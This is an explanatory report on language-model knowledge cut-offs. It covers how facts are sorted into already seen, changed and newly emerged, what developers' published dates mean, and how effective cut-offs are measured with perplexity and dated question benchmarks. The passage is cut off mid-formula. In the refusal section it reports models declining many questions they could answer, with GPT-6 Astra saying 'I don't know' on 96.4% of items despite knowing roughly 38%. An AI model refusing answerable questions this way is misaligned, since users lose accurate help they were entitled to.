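# Knowledge cut-off dates in language models and how they sort facts into already seen, changed and newly emerged

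## What a knowledge cut-off is and the three kinds of fact it creates

A knowledge cut-off is the date after which a language model's training text contains little or no information about events. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Most of their factual knowledge comes from text that a developer collected before training, which cannot include anything that happened after it was collected. A model with a cut-off in early 2024 may well name the winner of a 2019 election unaided, but to name the winner of a 2026 election it has to guess or use information from outside its training.

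The cut-off splits facts into three kinds. An already-seen fact was the same before the cut-off as it is today. A changed fact was different then. A newly emerged fact is about something that had not yet happened or did not yet exist.

### From text to stored knowledge

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training. A program hides the next word of a passage (or, in some designs, a few words in the middle), and the model assigns probabilities to the words that could fill the gap. The program then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the correct words slightly more probable. Over trillions of words, the weights come to store facts as a by-product, because facts help the model predict hidden words. For example, storing a person's birthday helps it predict the date in their biography.

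*How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters* (Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer, 2020) gives an example using T5, a Google model trained to fill in missing words. In pretraining, T5 has to complete a sentence about Franklin D. Roosevelt's birth in January 1882. Later it is asked when Roosevelt was born and has to produce the year from its weights, with no text to consult. What a model can answer in this way is its stored knowledge. Most papers call it "parametric knowledge", since weights are also called parameters.

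*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every training stage for a family of models with public data and code, developed by the Allen Institute for AI. The institute first trained the larger model, which has 32 billion weights, on about 5.5 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words). The next stage, midtraining, used much smaller mixes of text chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering. The model then trained on long documents so that it could handle longer inputs. Finally, post-training turned it into an assistant using worked examples, comparisons between better and worse answers, and rewards for answers that a program could check.

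Commercial developers disclose less, but the process they describe is similar. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 lists public web text, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models as training data, describes pretraining followed by post-training, and gives a cut-off of June 2026. The card is dated 1 September 2026, so the model's knowledge was at least two months out of date at release.

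Each training stage uses its own text, and a later stage can include newer documents than the original web crawl. This is one reason to distinguish the reported cut-off, the date a developer publishes, from the effective cut-off, the date up to which a model's answers show knowledge of a given subject.

### Why the weights then stay fixed

A model's weights normally do not change after release, and conversations with users do not alter them. This is partly because training takes time and money. Ettinger and colleagues counted about 56 days from the start of training to the evaluation of their 32-billion-weight reasoning model, on a cluster of 1,024 high-end processors. At two dollars per processor-hour, that comes to $2.75 million, and the largest commercial models cost far more.

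A cheaper option is to continue training on recent text alone, but this can make a model lose facts that are still true, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. In *Towards Continual Knowledge Learning of Language Models*, Jang, Ye and colleagues (2021) continued pretraining a T5 model on 221,779 recent news articles, a corpus about 750 times smaller than the web crawl used in its original pretraining. Accuracy on facts that the news had updated rose from 1.6% to 10.2%, while accuracy on unchanged facts fell from 24.2% to 12.9%. Methods that freeze some or all of the old weights and add new ones did better, but even with the best of them, accuracy on unchanged facts fell by about four points.

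Updating a released model also poses an administrative problem. Its benchmark report, safety review and integration tests all refer to one exact file, and changing the weights produces a different one. In *In-Cell Learning*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026) address this using compressed models, which store each weight as a rounded value. Their method writes in new facts by adjusting each weight only within the range that rounds to the same stored value, so rounding again restores the original file. On published compressed versions of two open model families, Qwen3 and Gemma, it wrote in 83–99% of a set of real facts. Some forgetting remains. After a full cycle of updates, Liu and colleagues measured a drop of 13.7 points on HellaSwag, a common-sense test.

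### Newer information at the moment of asking

The usual way to give a model newer information without changing its weights is to include it in the prompt, the text the model receives before it answers. Retrieval does this by searching a document collection and adding the results to the prompt. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020) gave retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, its name. The paper combined a model's stored knowledge with a searchable external memory and showed that replacing that memory could update the answers as the world changed. Web search in a chatbot works the same way, with the internet as the collection.

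Supplying text to a model doesn't remove its stored knowledge, and the text can itself be old. *ViAdminShift* (2026) is a set of test questions about Vietnamese addresses after a 2025 reform that merged provinces. Small models gave outdated answers to 2–19% of the questions when given only a passage from after the reform, and to 14–30% when also given an older passage of the same type. Five models that already had the new names in their stored knowledge gave outdated answers to 5% or fewer even with both passages, but they also differed from the small models in size or maker, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

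A tester has to specify what the model may consult, because outside text can supply an answer. In a closed-book test the model gets only the question, so a right answer comes from stored knowledge or from luck. Roberts and colleagues introduced the term "closed-book" by analogy with a student who must memorise everything before the exam, and they called a system "open-book" if it searched for its own material. *EvoWiki* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2024) uses "open-book" more narrowly, for a test in which the tester supplies a passage that contains the correct answer. This narrower sense is more useful for comparing kinds of fact. Retrieval lies between these closed-book and open-book conditions, since the search may not find the right passage.

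### The three kinds of fact, defined

Let a(f, t) be the correct answer to question f at time t, let c be the model's cut-off, and let n be the present. Then the fact is

- **already seen** if a(f, c) = a(f, n);
- **changed** if a(f, c) and a(f, n) both exist and differ;
- **newly emerged** if a(f, c) does not exist and a(f, n) does.

*Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same comparison to decide whether a fact has changed. It takes dated lists of office-holders, coaches and owners from the April 2026 version of Wikidata, a public database. One of the paper's models, Llama 2, has a cut-off of September 2022 in its analysis. The table applies the definitions to Llama 2 and to an imaginary model with a cut-off a year later.

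| Question | Answer, Sept 2022 | Answer, Sept 2023 | Answer, April 2026 | Label if c = Sept 2022 | Label if c = Sept 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where was Barack Obama born? | Honolulu | Honolulu | Honolulu | already seen | already seen |
| Who is the governor of Pennsylvania? | Tom Wolf | Josh Shapiro | Josh Shapiro | changed | already seen |
| Which institute released Olmo 3? | none | none | Allen Institute for AI | newly emerged | newly emerged |

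Shapiro took office in January 2023. His governorship is a changed fact for the model with the earlier cut-off and an already seen fact for the other. Whether a fact counts as "changed" or "newly emerged" therefore depends on the model's cut-off, so a test set sorted for one model has to be sorted again for the next.

The definitions are simple, but the wording of a question can make them hard to apply. Jang and colleagues count "Cristiano Ronaldo played for ___ in 2010" as a fact that cannot change. Without the year, the answer changed in 2021, when he left Juventus for Manchester United. Adding a year can also make an existing fact look new. "Who governs Pennsylvania in 2024?" had no correct answer in September 2022, so read literally, it asks for a newly emerged fact. Elbadry and colleagues avoid this by labelling the undated fact (Pennsylvania, head of government) and treating the year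 as part of the query.

Some answers change and then change back. Donald Trump was president of the United States in April 2019 and is president again in 2026, but Joe Biden held the office in between. The formula compares only the answers at the two end dates, so it classes this fact as "already seen", and a model whose training text stops in 2019 gives the right name by coincidence. A stricter version would require the answer to stay the same throughout, which would require records from the years between.

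Finally, some questions had an answer at the cut-off but no longer have one, such as who leads a province that has since merged into its neighbour. None of the three labels fits these questions. Elbadry and colleagues exclude queries with no recorded holder on the date in question, which is probably sensible.

### Where the division comes from

The three-way division goes back at least to 2021, when Jang and colleagues needed it to measure the effects of continued training. They compared the text used to train the original model with the newer text used to update it. Invariant knowledge was present in the old text and could not conflict with the new. Updated knowledge was a point on which the two texts conflicted, such as the name of the US president. New knowledge appeared only in the newer text. Their test had 17,474 invariant items, 924 updated ones and 797 that met the strict definition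 of new. Eleven hired experts searched the old web crawl to check the updated and new items. This standard is demanding because a fact counts as new only if it is absent from the actual training text, which outsiders cannot check when a developer keeps that text private.

In *Carpe Diem*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2023) used monthly copies of Wikipedia from February to August 2023 as a public stand-in for the training text. To build their test, EvolvingQA, they had GPT-3.5 write questions about passages that were unchanged, new or edited. They defined new knowledge as knowledge that did not exist before, and updated knowledge as knowledge that invalidates something earlier.

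New text does not always describe a new fact, since Wikipedia's editors keep adding old history. A model whose training stopped at the February copy scored almost the same on the new questions from March (4.8%) as on the unchanged ones (5.2%). Kim and colleagues suggest that some questions revealed their own answers, that others could be guessed, and that the model's earlier training on other sources may have helped. Old history newly added to Wikipedia probably also contributed to the similar scores.

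In EvoWiki, Tang and colleagues made the model's own cut-off the reference point. They compared dated copies of Wikidata and Wikipedia to sort facts into three classes, which they named stable, evolved and uncharted. The definitions above follow theirs. *Bring Your Own Knowledge* (2025), a survey of methods for adding knowledge to models, groups the work of Jang and Kim under one scheme and gives each class its own task, which is to retain invariant knowledge, remove outdated knowledge or acquire new knowledge.

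### An opportunity to learn

All three labels are based on dates, so they describe the model's opportunity to learn a fact and do not show that it did. Roberts and colleagues wrote in 2020 that the training objective offers "no guarantees as to whether a model will learn a fact or not". Before any further training, the T5 model that Jang and colleagues started from completed only 24% of the invariant sentences correctly.

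The cleanest evidence comes from models whose training text anyone can search. In *NanoKnow*, Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026) studied nanochat, a family of small models trained on a public collection of 97 million web documents. For each question in Natural Questions, a standard set of real Google queries, they searched the collection for documents containing the answer and used another model to check that the document actually answered the question. They found such a document for about two thirds of the questions. On these, the largest nanochat models (2.2 billion weights) got 27–28% right closed-book and 52–53% right with a passage containing the answer in the prompt.

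The larger models were more than twice as accurate on questions whose answers appeared in more than fifty training documents as on those whose answers appeared in one to five. Whether the answer appeared at all made an even larger difference. A 1.9-billion-weight version scored about 20% by exact match on questions with an answer in the training text and 0.8% on the rest. In this experiment, it was therefore nearly necessary for the answer to be in the training text, but far from sufficient, at least for models this small. Much larger models retain more, but the same principle applies.

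Elbadry and colleagues give an example of a changed fact. When they asked Llama 2 who coaches the football club Paris Saint-Germain in 2026, it named Thomas Tuchel. The correct answer was Luis Enrique, and Tuchel had left even before the model's cut-off. The fact still counts as changed because the label depends on the record, not on the model's answer.

The same test result means different things for different kinds of fact. A closed-book score of 30% measures memory if the facts were already seen, but if they are newly emerged, it suggests that the questions were guessable or that the cut-off was later than the tester supposed. Similarly, a model trained on correct text from 2022 would name Tom Wolf as governor of Pennsylvania, but a model with a cut-off in late 2023 that gives the same answer has failed to learn or recall the change.

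## What published cut-off dates mean and why knowledge ends unevenly

To sort facts for a model, a tester first needs the model's cut-off date, c. Most large developers publish a date in their documentation, but they don't all mean the same thing by it, and some publish more than one for the same model.

### What developers publish

Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 4.5* page lists a "reliable knowledge cutoff" of February 2025 and a "training data cutoff" of July 2025 for the model, which was released in October 2025. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* page defines the reliable date as "the date through which the model's knowledge is most extensive and reliable". The training data cutoff is when the training text ends. Anthropic's help page *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives only the July 2025 date for Haiku 4.5.

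The five-month gap between Haiku 4.5's two dates can change a fact's label. Pope Francis died in April 2025, and the cardinals elected Leo XIV in May. The pope's identity is therefore a changed fact for Haiku 4.5 if c is February and an already seen fact if c is July. The training data may mention Leo XIV as pope, but probably in far less text than Francis. A cautious tester would leave out facts that changed between the two dates, or report them separately.

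Anthropic does not explain the gap on these pages. The software news site InfoQ (2025) described the training data as public internet information "through February 2025" plus licensed, contractor-written and user data. Perhaps the web text stops in February and only the other material runs to July. If so, the model may have been trained on almost no news from those five months.

The two dates have converged for newer Claude models. Fable 5.1 has June 2026 for both, and in October 2026 Anthropic's *Models overview* gave June 2026 for all four models in the line-up. The overview refers readers to the company's Transparency Hub for each model's two dates. The Hub gives a knowledge cut-off of May 2026 for Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic, 2026), but its entries for Fable 5.1 and the newer 5.5 models list no cut-off.

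OpenAI's documentation lists one cut-off date per model. The *GPT-6 Astra* page gives a "knowledge cutoff" of 30 April 2026 but doesn't define the term. According to a legal disclosure for the same model, OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the company crawled the web from about March 2013 to May 2026 and collected some of the data as late as August 2026, a few weeks before the European launch on 3 September.

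Data collected in August does not necessarily contain news from August. The disclosure lists exercises by experienced professionals and synthetic text from GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 as training material. An accounting exercise from July 2026 counts as July data even if every fact in it dates from 2020. The last collection date is therefore an upper limit on how recent the model's knowledge can be, but a poor estimate of where that knowledge ends.

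Google is unusually open about a model's knowledge ending at different dates in different domains. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) model card lists a cut-off of March 2026, with a warning that in some domains users may find the model's knowledge "limited to January 2025", as with the rest of the Gemini 3 family. The card does not name the domains with this fourteen-month gap. Google built the model on an earlier Gemini 3 model, so later training probably added recent text on only some subjects.

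Other developers publish no cut-off date. DeepSeek's model card for its open-weight V4 models (DeepSeek, 2026) gives a release date of 24 April 2026 and describes the training data, but gives no date for it.

### The European disclosure form

A second source for cut-off dates is the summary of training content that the EU's AI Act now requires developers of general-purpose models to publish on an official template. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) includes a field for the month and year in which the developer last acquired or collected training data. Developers must also indicate whether they keep training the model on new data after that date. The summary covers every stage from pretraining to post-training, but not documents that a model retrieves while answering. Developers give the start and end dates of their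 own web crawling in a separate field.

The obligation took effect on 2 August 2025, but developers of models already on the market by that date have until August 2027 to comply. The EU's AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and can fine developers up to 3% of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Compliance was slow at first. Some months before enforcement began, the ADAPT Centre's *New Findings from a Mozilla-funded project at the AI Accountability Lab* counted only four providers with published summaries, all of them small or open-source. After enforcement began, the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* page linked to 80 summaries. It also listed 46 models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, that seemed to need a summary but for which the researchers could find none.

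DeepSeek's public summary of its training data shows how little a completed form can reveal. Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) needed cut-offs for six models in *RE-SEARCH* to test them on research papers the models had not seen. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash they used this summary, in which the company states that it collected some of the data no later than about May 2025. Read literally, this sets no end date for the rest of the data. OpenAI uses almost the same wording for its August date. Gao and colleagues also cite a behavioural audit, HindsightBench, that puts the effective cut-off of DeepSeek-V4-Flash at July 2025. If the audit is right, the training text continues past May. The AI Accountability Lab graded DeepSeek's summary D+ for both transparency and usefulness.

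Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) gives Gemini 3 Pro's knowledge cut-off, January 2025, as the latest collection date and notes that Google may update models later. But Google also states that it used Gemini 3 models to generate synthetic training data. Those models could not have produced anything until Google had trained them, so some of the family's data must be newer than January 2025.

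Even a precise answer would give only the latest date in the data. Two models could share that date even if one was trained on ten times as much text from the final year as the other. The European Commission designed the form mainly to help copyright holders and others enforce their rights, and it explicitly leaves the exact mix of sources confidential.

### Release dates and the model's own answer

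If a developer doesn't publish a cut-off date, the release date still sets an upper bound on it, since a model cannot have trained on text from after its developer finished it. The bound is loose because the developer has to collect and filter text, train the model and test it before release. The gaps below are in calendar months.

| Model | Release | Date for its knowledge or data | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
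| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | May 2026 | 2 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | June 2026 | 3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | April 2026 | 5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | September 2026 (date of card) | March 2026; January 2025 in some domains | 6; 20 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | October 2025 | February 2025 (reliable knowledge); July 2025 (training data) | 8; 3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | January 2025 | 10 |
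| DeepSeek V4 | April 2026 | about May 2025 (some of the data) | 11 |

Someone who used Gemini 3 Pro's release date as its cut-off would label ten months of changes as already seen. The model would then appear to be bad at recalling facts that were probably never in its training data.

The upper bound also applies only to one fixed version of a model. A developer can put new weights behind an old name, and a chatbot with web search can report today's news whatever its weights contain, so testers should record the exact version and turn search off. For example, Anthropic's short name for Haiku 4.5 points to a version whose full name ends in 20251001, meaning 1 October 2025.

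Asking a model for its cut-off is quick but unreliable. The model has no record of its own training, so it answers by producing probable words, as it does for any other question. Most of its pretraining text was written before any public description of the model existed, but that text contains many statements about the cut-offs of older models. Synthetic data can add to the confusion, because text generated by an older model may state that model's cut-off, which is wrong for the new one.

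Developers can supply the correct cut-off date in post-training or in the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a user's first message. When a tester asks for the date, the model repeats it, so the tester learns nothing beyond what the documentation already gives. The Allen Institute for AI's article *Tracing knowledge cutoffs* (2025) adds that a model's knowledge of a topic can be much older than the date it states.

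### Measuring the age of a model's text

*Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) provides the main evidence for that last point. It introduced the term "effective cutoff" and measured it on models that newer ones have long since replaced, including Pythia, RedPajama, Falcon, OLMo (the predecessor of Olmo 3) and Meta's original LLaMA. Much of their training text is public, so the researchers could estimate a date from a model's behaviour and then check the text for an explanation.

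Their measure is perplexity, which expresses how badly a model predicts a given text. For a text of N tokens x₁ … x_N,

PPL = exp( −(1/N) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁) ),

where p is the probability that the model assigned to each token given the ones before it. If a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their geometric mean is 1/4 and the perplexity is 4. The model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Text that resembles the training data tends to have low perplexity.

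Perplexity can date a model's knowledge because pages change. A Wikipedia article from 2022 names Tom Wolf as governor of Pennsylvania, and the 2023 version names Josh Shapiro. If a model was trained mostly on the older version, "Tom Wolf" will be more predictable to it, so the older version will have the lower perplexity. A single page is weak evidence because other edits, such as rearranged sentences, also change perplexity, but the average over thousands of pages is informative.

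Cheng and colleagues proceeded as follows:

1. They took about 5,000 of the most edited Wikipedia pages and downloaded one version of each page per month from April 2016 to April 2023, 85 versions in all.
2. They computed each model's perplexity on the first 512 tokens of every version.
3. For each month, they discarded the highest and lowest 2.5% of values and averaged the rest to get P(m). This removed oddities such as a page that had briefly become a redirect.
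4. They rescaled each model's averages to run from 0 to 1, using (P(m) − P_min) / (P_max − P_min), and called the result relative perplexity.
5. They took the month with the lowest value as the model's effective cut-off for Wikipedia.

Rescaling the curves to a range of 0 to 1 makes their shapes comparable across models, but it hides whether the differences in perplexity are large or tiny. Some curves also have a broad, shallow minimum, and Cheng and colleagues advise reading the effective cut-off as a spread of dates.

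The method seems fairly stable. Within the Pythia and LLaMA families, small and large models had their minimum at the same date. Three other comparisons used fewer pages, and their results held with 100 pages but became erratic at 50.

The researchers built a search index over nearly four trillion tokens of training text to find out which versions each model had read. They searched it for the opening of each Wikipedia page and compared the ten best matches with all the monthly versions. If a match differed from some version by less than 20% of its length, they counted it as a copy and assigned it to the closest month.

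### What the measurements found

Pythia and two similar models, GPT-Neo and GPT-J, were trained on the Pile, a public collection that includes a copy of Wikipedia from March 2020. As their documentation would suggest, their perplexity dropped sharply at that month.

RedPajama's training text included a complete Wikipedia copy from March 2023, but its perplexity was lowest on versions from mid-2019, almost four years earlier. This happened because older versions outnumbered the 2023 copy. In the search index of the training text, over 80% of the Wikipedia documents were versions from before 2023, which had come in through general web crawls.

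FalconRW's developers removed all wikipedia.org pages from its training data. The model still clearly matched Wikipedia text from late 2019 to early 2021 best, because the data included copies of Wikipedia from other websites.

Cheng and colleagues got a clearer result when they repeated the test with 500 *New York Times* articles for each month from January 2016 to July 2020. For the models with web crawls ending in 2020, perplexity began to rise early that year, as expected. Newspapers publish most articles once, so few old versions appear in the training data alongside the current one.

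A changed fact has a previous answer, which old copies of a page keep repeating. A newly emerged fact has no previous answer, and neither does a fact that first appeared shortly before the cut-off. Old copies should therefore cause the most errors about facts that changed in the last few years before the training data was collected. A tester who trusts the reported cut-off would class these facts as already seen, although the training data may contain the old answer far more often than the new one.

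This step from text to facts is an inference, because Cheng and colleagues did not ask the models any questions. A model could predict the 2019 wording of a page best and still have learned the result of a 2022 election from news reports. Their sample of heavily edited pages also overrepresents subjects on which versions differ a lot. Ai2 suggests that models may often rely on dated documents when answering factual questions, which is plausible but goes somewhat further than the experiment, because perplexity alone cannot establish it.

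### Why old text survives

Cheng and colleagues identify two causes. The first is that new web crawls contain old pages. Most of the models they studied relied on Common Crawl, a public archive that regularly copies a large part of the web. Each crawl is dated by when the pages were copied, which can be years after they were written. Abandoned websites and unofficial copies of Wikipedia stay online for years, so a crawl from 2023 contains many page versions dating back to 2016. A developer who adds the latest crawl to update a model therefore also adds more old text.

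The other cause is that deduplication, the step that should remove repeated text, is imperfect. Most filters check for identical or nearly identical strings, so they easily miss copies of a page that differ only in spacing or citation numbering. C4, a cleaned-up crawl from April 2019 that Google made for T5, was supposed to keep only one copy of any repeated three-sentence passage, but Cheng and colleagues found pages in it that differed only in spacing. The official Wikipedia copy of a page usually appears once, while old versions have had more time to spread across the web, and each surviving copy gives them more weight in training.

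A comparison of two Pythia models comes close to a controlled experiment on this point. One was trained on the Pile, whose creators had deliberately included the March 2020 Wikipedia three times, and the other on a deduplicated version of the Pile. In the second model, the sharp minimum at March 2020 disappeared and the effective cut-off for Wikipedia moved earlier. Deduplication had removed the repeats of the newest version but left scattered older versions, which differed enough to escape the filter.

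### The thin last months

A third reason for unevenness, which applies even to a perfectly filtered collection, is that people keep writing about an event long after it happens. Suppose an event leads to 100 web pages in its first month and 20 more in each later month. A crawl at the end of twelve months will find 320 pages about it, while a crawl at the end of the first month will find 100 at most. Any training text therefore has less coverage of the final months before collection, especially of minor events that only a few pages ever mention.

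Gu and colleagues found with nanochat that models recall a fact more reliably when many training documents contain it, so the number of pages matters. Thin coverage would be a good reason for a developer to publish a reliable-knowledge date earlier than its training-data date, although Anthropic does not give this as its reason. Thin coverage also means that a model's knowledge probably fades out over several months.

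It is harder to say how much each cause matters in 2026 models. The conditions for these causes still exist. OpenAI lists Common Crawl among the sources for GPT-6 Astra, along with its own crawls going back to 2013, and it deduplicates public datasets before training. Google's note about Gemini 3.8 Flash points to another cause, which Cheng and colleagues did not study. Later training can update only some subjects, and this may become more important as developers release several models from one base. However, developers have had two years to act on the 2024 findings, for example by deliberately repeating recent text as the Pile's creators did, and their public documents do not show whether they have.

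Outsiders can't repeat the whole 2024 study on these models, because explaining the results required the training text. Marc Marone, a co-author, told Ai2 that the team had also run its method on some closed models but could not verify the findings as it could for Olmo.

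## Locating the end of a model's knowledge from its answers

Perplexity probing needs the probabilities that a model assigns to a given text, which most commercial services do not release. Anyone with access to a model can ask it questions, though, and the answers are enough to estimate an effective cut-off. The procedure has four steps:

1. Collect questions about events, each dated by when its answer became public and unanswerable before then.
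2. Ask them closed-book.
3. Average the scores for each month.
4. Find where the average falls.

The tester still has to choose what to ask about, whether the model may answer "I don't know", and what shape of decline in accuracy to look for. Each choice can shift the estimated cut-off date by months.

### News questions

Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) built *LLMLagBench* from about 80,000 news items published between 2021 and 2025. They grouped the items by topic within each day, and a language model, DeepSeek-V3, drafted about 8,400 questions from the widely reported stories. The researchers checked every draft by hand and kept 1,713, about seven per week. One example is who was shot outside a New York hotel on 4 December 2024 (Brian Thompson, the head of UnitedHealthcare). They discarded questions that anyone could answer in advance, such as the date of Cinco de Mayo in 2021, and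 questions about old events mentioned in newer articles.

Some guessable questions remain. A tennis semi-final has only two possible winners, so a model that knows nothing about the match can guess the winner half the time.

Every model received the same prompt, with instructions not to speculate and to write "I don't know" if it did not know the answer. DeepSeek-V3 then scored each reply against the reference answer, giving 0 points for no agreement, 1 for partial agreement and 2 for full agreement. On a sample of 500 questions, its scores agreed well with those of two human annotators (Cohen's kappa of 0.81 and 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

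### Fitting a step

The scores in the table come from the public leaderboard that Pęzik and colleagues maintain. They are monthly means for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025. The two right-hand columns show curves fitted to those ten scores for this report.

| Month | Mean score (0–2) | Fitted step | Fitted slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 1.43 | 1.41 | 1.52 |
| November 2024 | 1.61 | 1.41 | 1.52 |
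| December 2024 | 1.50 | 1.41 | 1.52 |
| January 2025 | 1.09 | 1.41 | 1.07 |
| February 2025 | 0.62 | 0.26 | 0.63 |
| March 2025 | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| April 2025 | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| May 2025 | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| June 2025 | 0.00 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| July 2025 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.18 |

The simplest assumption is that knowledge ends in one step, from one average level to a lower one. The best place for the step is the break that gives the smallest sum of squared distances between the scores and the mean on their side of it. The sum is 3.61 with no break, 0.89 with a break after December, 0.43 after January and 0.77 after February. January is therefore the last month of the higher level, and the leaderboard also gives January 2025 as the model's main fall. It lists Anthropic's own date as August 2025, which is probably the training-data date and not the earlier reliable-knowledge date.

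A model's knowledge may fall more than once, and adding breaks always improves the fit. With a break between every pair of months, the error would be zero and the result useless. Changepoint detection deals with this by charging for each break. Killick, Fearnhead and Eckley (2011), in *Optimal detection of changepoints with a linear computational cost*, describe the usual approach, which is to minimise

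Σ C(segment) + βm,

where m is the number of breaks, C measures how badly a single level fits each of the m + 1 segments between them, and β is the penalty per break. In the example, C is the squared error. If β is 0.5, one break costs 0.43 + 0.5 = 0.93, two cost at least 1.25, and the single step wins. If β is 0.15, two breaks win narrowly (0.545 against 0.577), and they fall after December and after February. The number of "cut-offs" in a model thus depends partly on a setting that the tester picks.

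Their algorithm, PELT (Pruned Exact Linear Time), finds the cheapest set of breaks without trying every combination. It reads the scores in order and stores F(s), the lowest possible cost of the first s scores. Whatever the best solution is, its last break comes after some earlier score t, so

F(s) = min over t < s of [ F(t) + C(scores t+1 to s) + β ], with F(0) = −β.

The pruning removes values of t that can never again be the best last break, so it never changes the answer. With squared error, the algorithm can permanently discard t once F(t) + C(scores t+1 to s) is at least F(s). In the example with β = 0.5, it can discard the "no break so far" option as soon as it has read the March score. When breaks keep occurring as the data grow, pruning makes the running time roughly proportional to the number of scores.

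### What the news questions found

Pęzik and colleagues ran PELT on the individual scores of 35 models, in date order. xAI's Grok-4 comes closest to a textbook case. Its scores averaged 1.67 until 18 November 2024, when they fell, and PELT detected a further fall at the start of January 2025. xAI reports a cut-off of November 2024. When the researchers asked Grok-4 for its cut-off, it gave a date in late 2023, about a year too early.

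Claude Sonnet 4's average score fell twice, from 1.25 to 0.93 in February 2023 and then to 0.05 in December 2024. The second drop is close to the reported cut-off of January 2025. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that the first may mark the end of an initial round of pretraining, followed by training on a smaller amount of newer text.

The results themselves make this explanation doubtful. Thirteen of the 35 models have a break in February 2023, and they come from nine developers, including Google, Meta, Amazon, Mistral and OpenAI. So many companies are unlikely to have stopped collecting most of their text in the same month. More likely, the questions changed, perhaps towards events with less coverage, which weaker models would forget first. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 have no dip at that point on the leaderboard.

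A gradual decline can also produce two breaks, because PELT can only fit flat segments. GPT-5's monthly score fell gradually from 1.86 in May 2024 to 0.03 in December, so the breaks that the leaderboard lists in June and October can be explained without two training phases.

GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, has only one break, on 3 September 2023, when its average dropped from 0.72 to 0.19. Pęzik and colleagues compare this with a declared cut-off of July 2024, but OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives June 2024, nine months after the break. (On the current leaderboard, the break is in August 2023.) The model's yearly averages fell from 0.79 for 2022 to 0.46 for 2023, 0.24 for 2024 and 0.11 for 2025, which looks more like a gradual decline than a sudden drop.

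Both dates for GPT-OSS-120B could be right. OpenAI describes the training data as focused on science, mathematics, coding and general knowledge. A model trained on little news would do badly on questions about news events, even those from well before its training text ended.

### When a model declines to answer

LLMLagBench scores "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer. This is a problem because developers often train models to decline questions about recent events. A model that declines to discuss an event covered in its training data gets the same score as one whose training data didn't cover it.

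Pęzik and colleagues therefore recorded refusals separately. Grok-4's refusal rate rose from 6.5% to 77.0% across its two breaks. They take the timing to suggest that refusals begin about where the training data ends. But each refusal lowers the score, so the score would fall as refusals rose even if the model could have answered the questions it refused.

A better check is to divide the average score by the share of questions that the model answered. Claude Sonnet 4 declined 28.7% of questions before February 2023 and 46.8% between then and December 2024. If every refusal scored zero, its answers averaged 1.25 / 0.713 = 1.75 in the earlier period and 0.93 / 0.532 = 1.75 in the later one. The whole fall in its average score in February 2023 therefore came from more refusals. The scores don't show whether the model knew less about the later events and was good at recognising this, or became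 more cautious about events it knew just as well. For GPT-OSS-120B, the same calculation gives 0.77 before its break and 0.28 after it, so its answers themselves got worse.

Asking the same questions with and without the option to decline can separate a model's knowledge from its caution. Li, Wan and colleagues (2026) did this in *FinCutBench* with 1,800 multiple-choice questions about financial facts from January to September 2026. GPT-6 Astra got 53.8% right when it had to choose one of four options. When it could also answer "I don't know", it did so 96.4% of the time, and its overall accuracy dropped to 3.5%, although it was right on 98.4% of the questions it answered.

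Some of the 53.8% came from lucky guesses. If the model knew a share k of the answers and picked at random from the four options on the rest, then k + (1 − k)/4 = 0.538, which gives k = 0.38. This estimate is rough because a model can also rule out one or two options without knowing the answer. Even so, a test that accepted "I don't know" would have missed most of what GPT-6 Astra knew about 2026. Four other models also lost accuracy when they could decline, but by less.

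### Financial questions and a sloping fall

In FinCutBench's main test, the model must always choose one of the answers offered. The test has 9,000 questions, 200 for each of the 45 months from January 2023 to September 2026. Each month's questions are divided equally among economic policy, industries and supply chains, market movements, and individual assets. Half are in Chinese about China and half are in English about the United States. In one question, the model must pick which of four days in August 2024 had the lowest S&P 500 close.

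Li and colleagues date each question by when the fact became public, so a July inflation figure published in August is dated to August. They ask every question three times and average the results.

**Testing for a decline.** A fitting program will return a date even for random scores, so Li and colleagues first test whether accuracy fell at all. They start with the model's release month and the twelve months before it, and divide this window into an earlier and a later part at every possible point. At one or more of these points, accuracy in the earlier part must be significantly above both 25%, the level of blind guessing, and accuracy in the later part. For a difference d between the two parts, their bound on the probability of a chance result is

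p = exp( −2d² / (1/N₁ + 1/N₂) ),

where N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of questions. With six earlier months and seven later ones, a drop of five percentage points gives p ≈ 0.04, and a drop of ten gives p ≈ 0.000002. The bound is cautious, and Li and colleagues tighten it further to allow for the many dividing points. If the test fails, or the later fit is unstable, they add six earlier months and try again with a stricter threshold (0.025, then 0.0083, and so on). This keeps the chance of a false alarm for any one model below 5%.

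**Fitting the curve.** In place of a step, they fit a high plateau, a straight slope and a low plateau:

A(t) = L + (H − L) × (B − t) / (B − S) for months between S and B,

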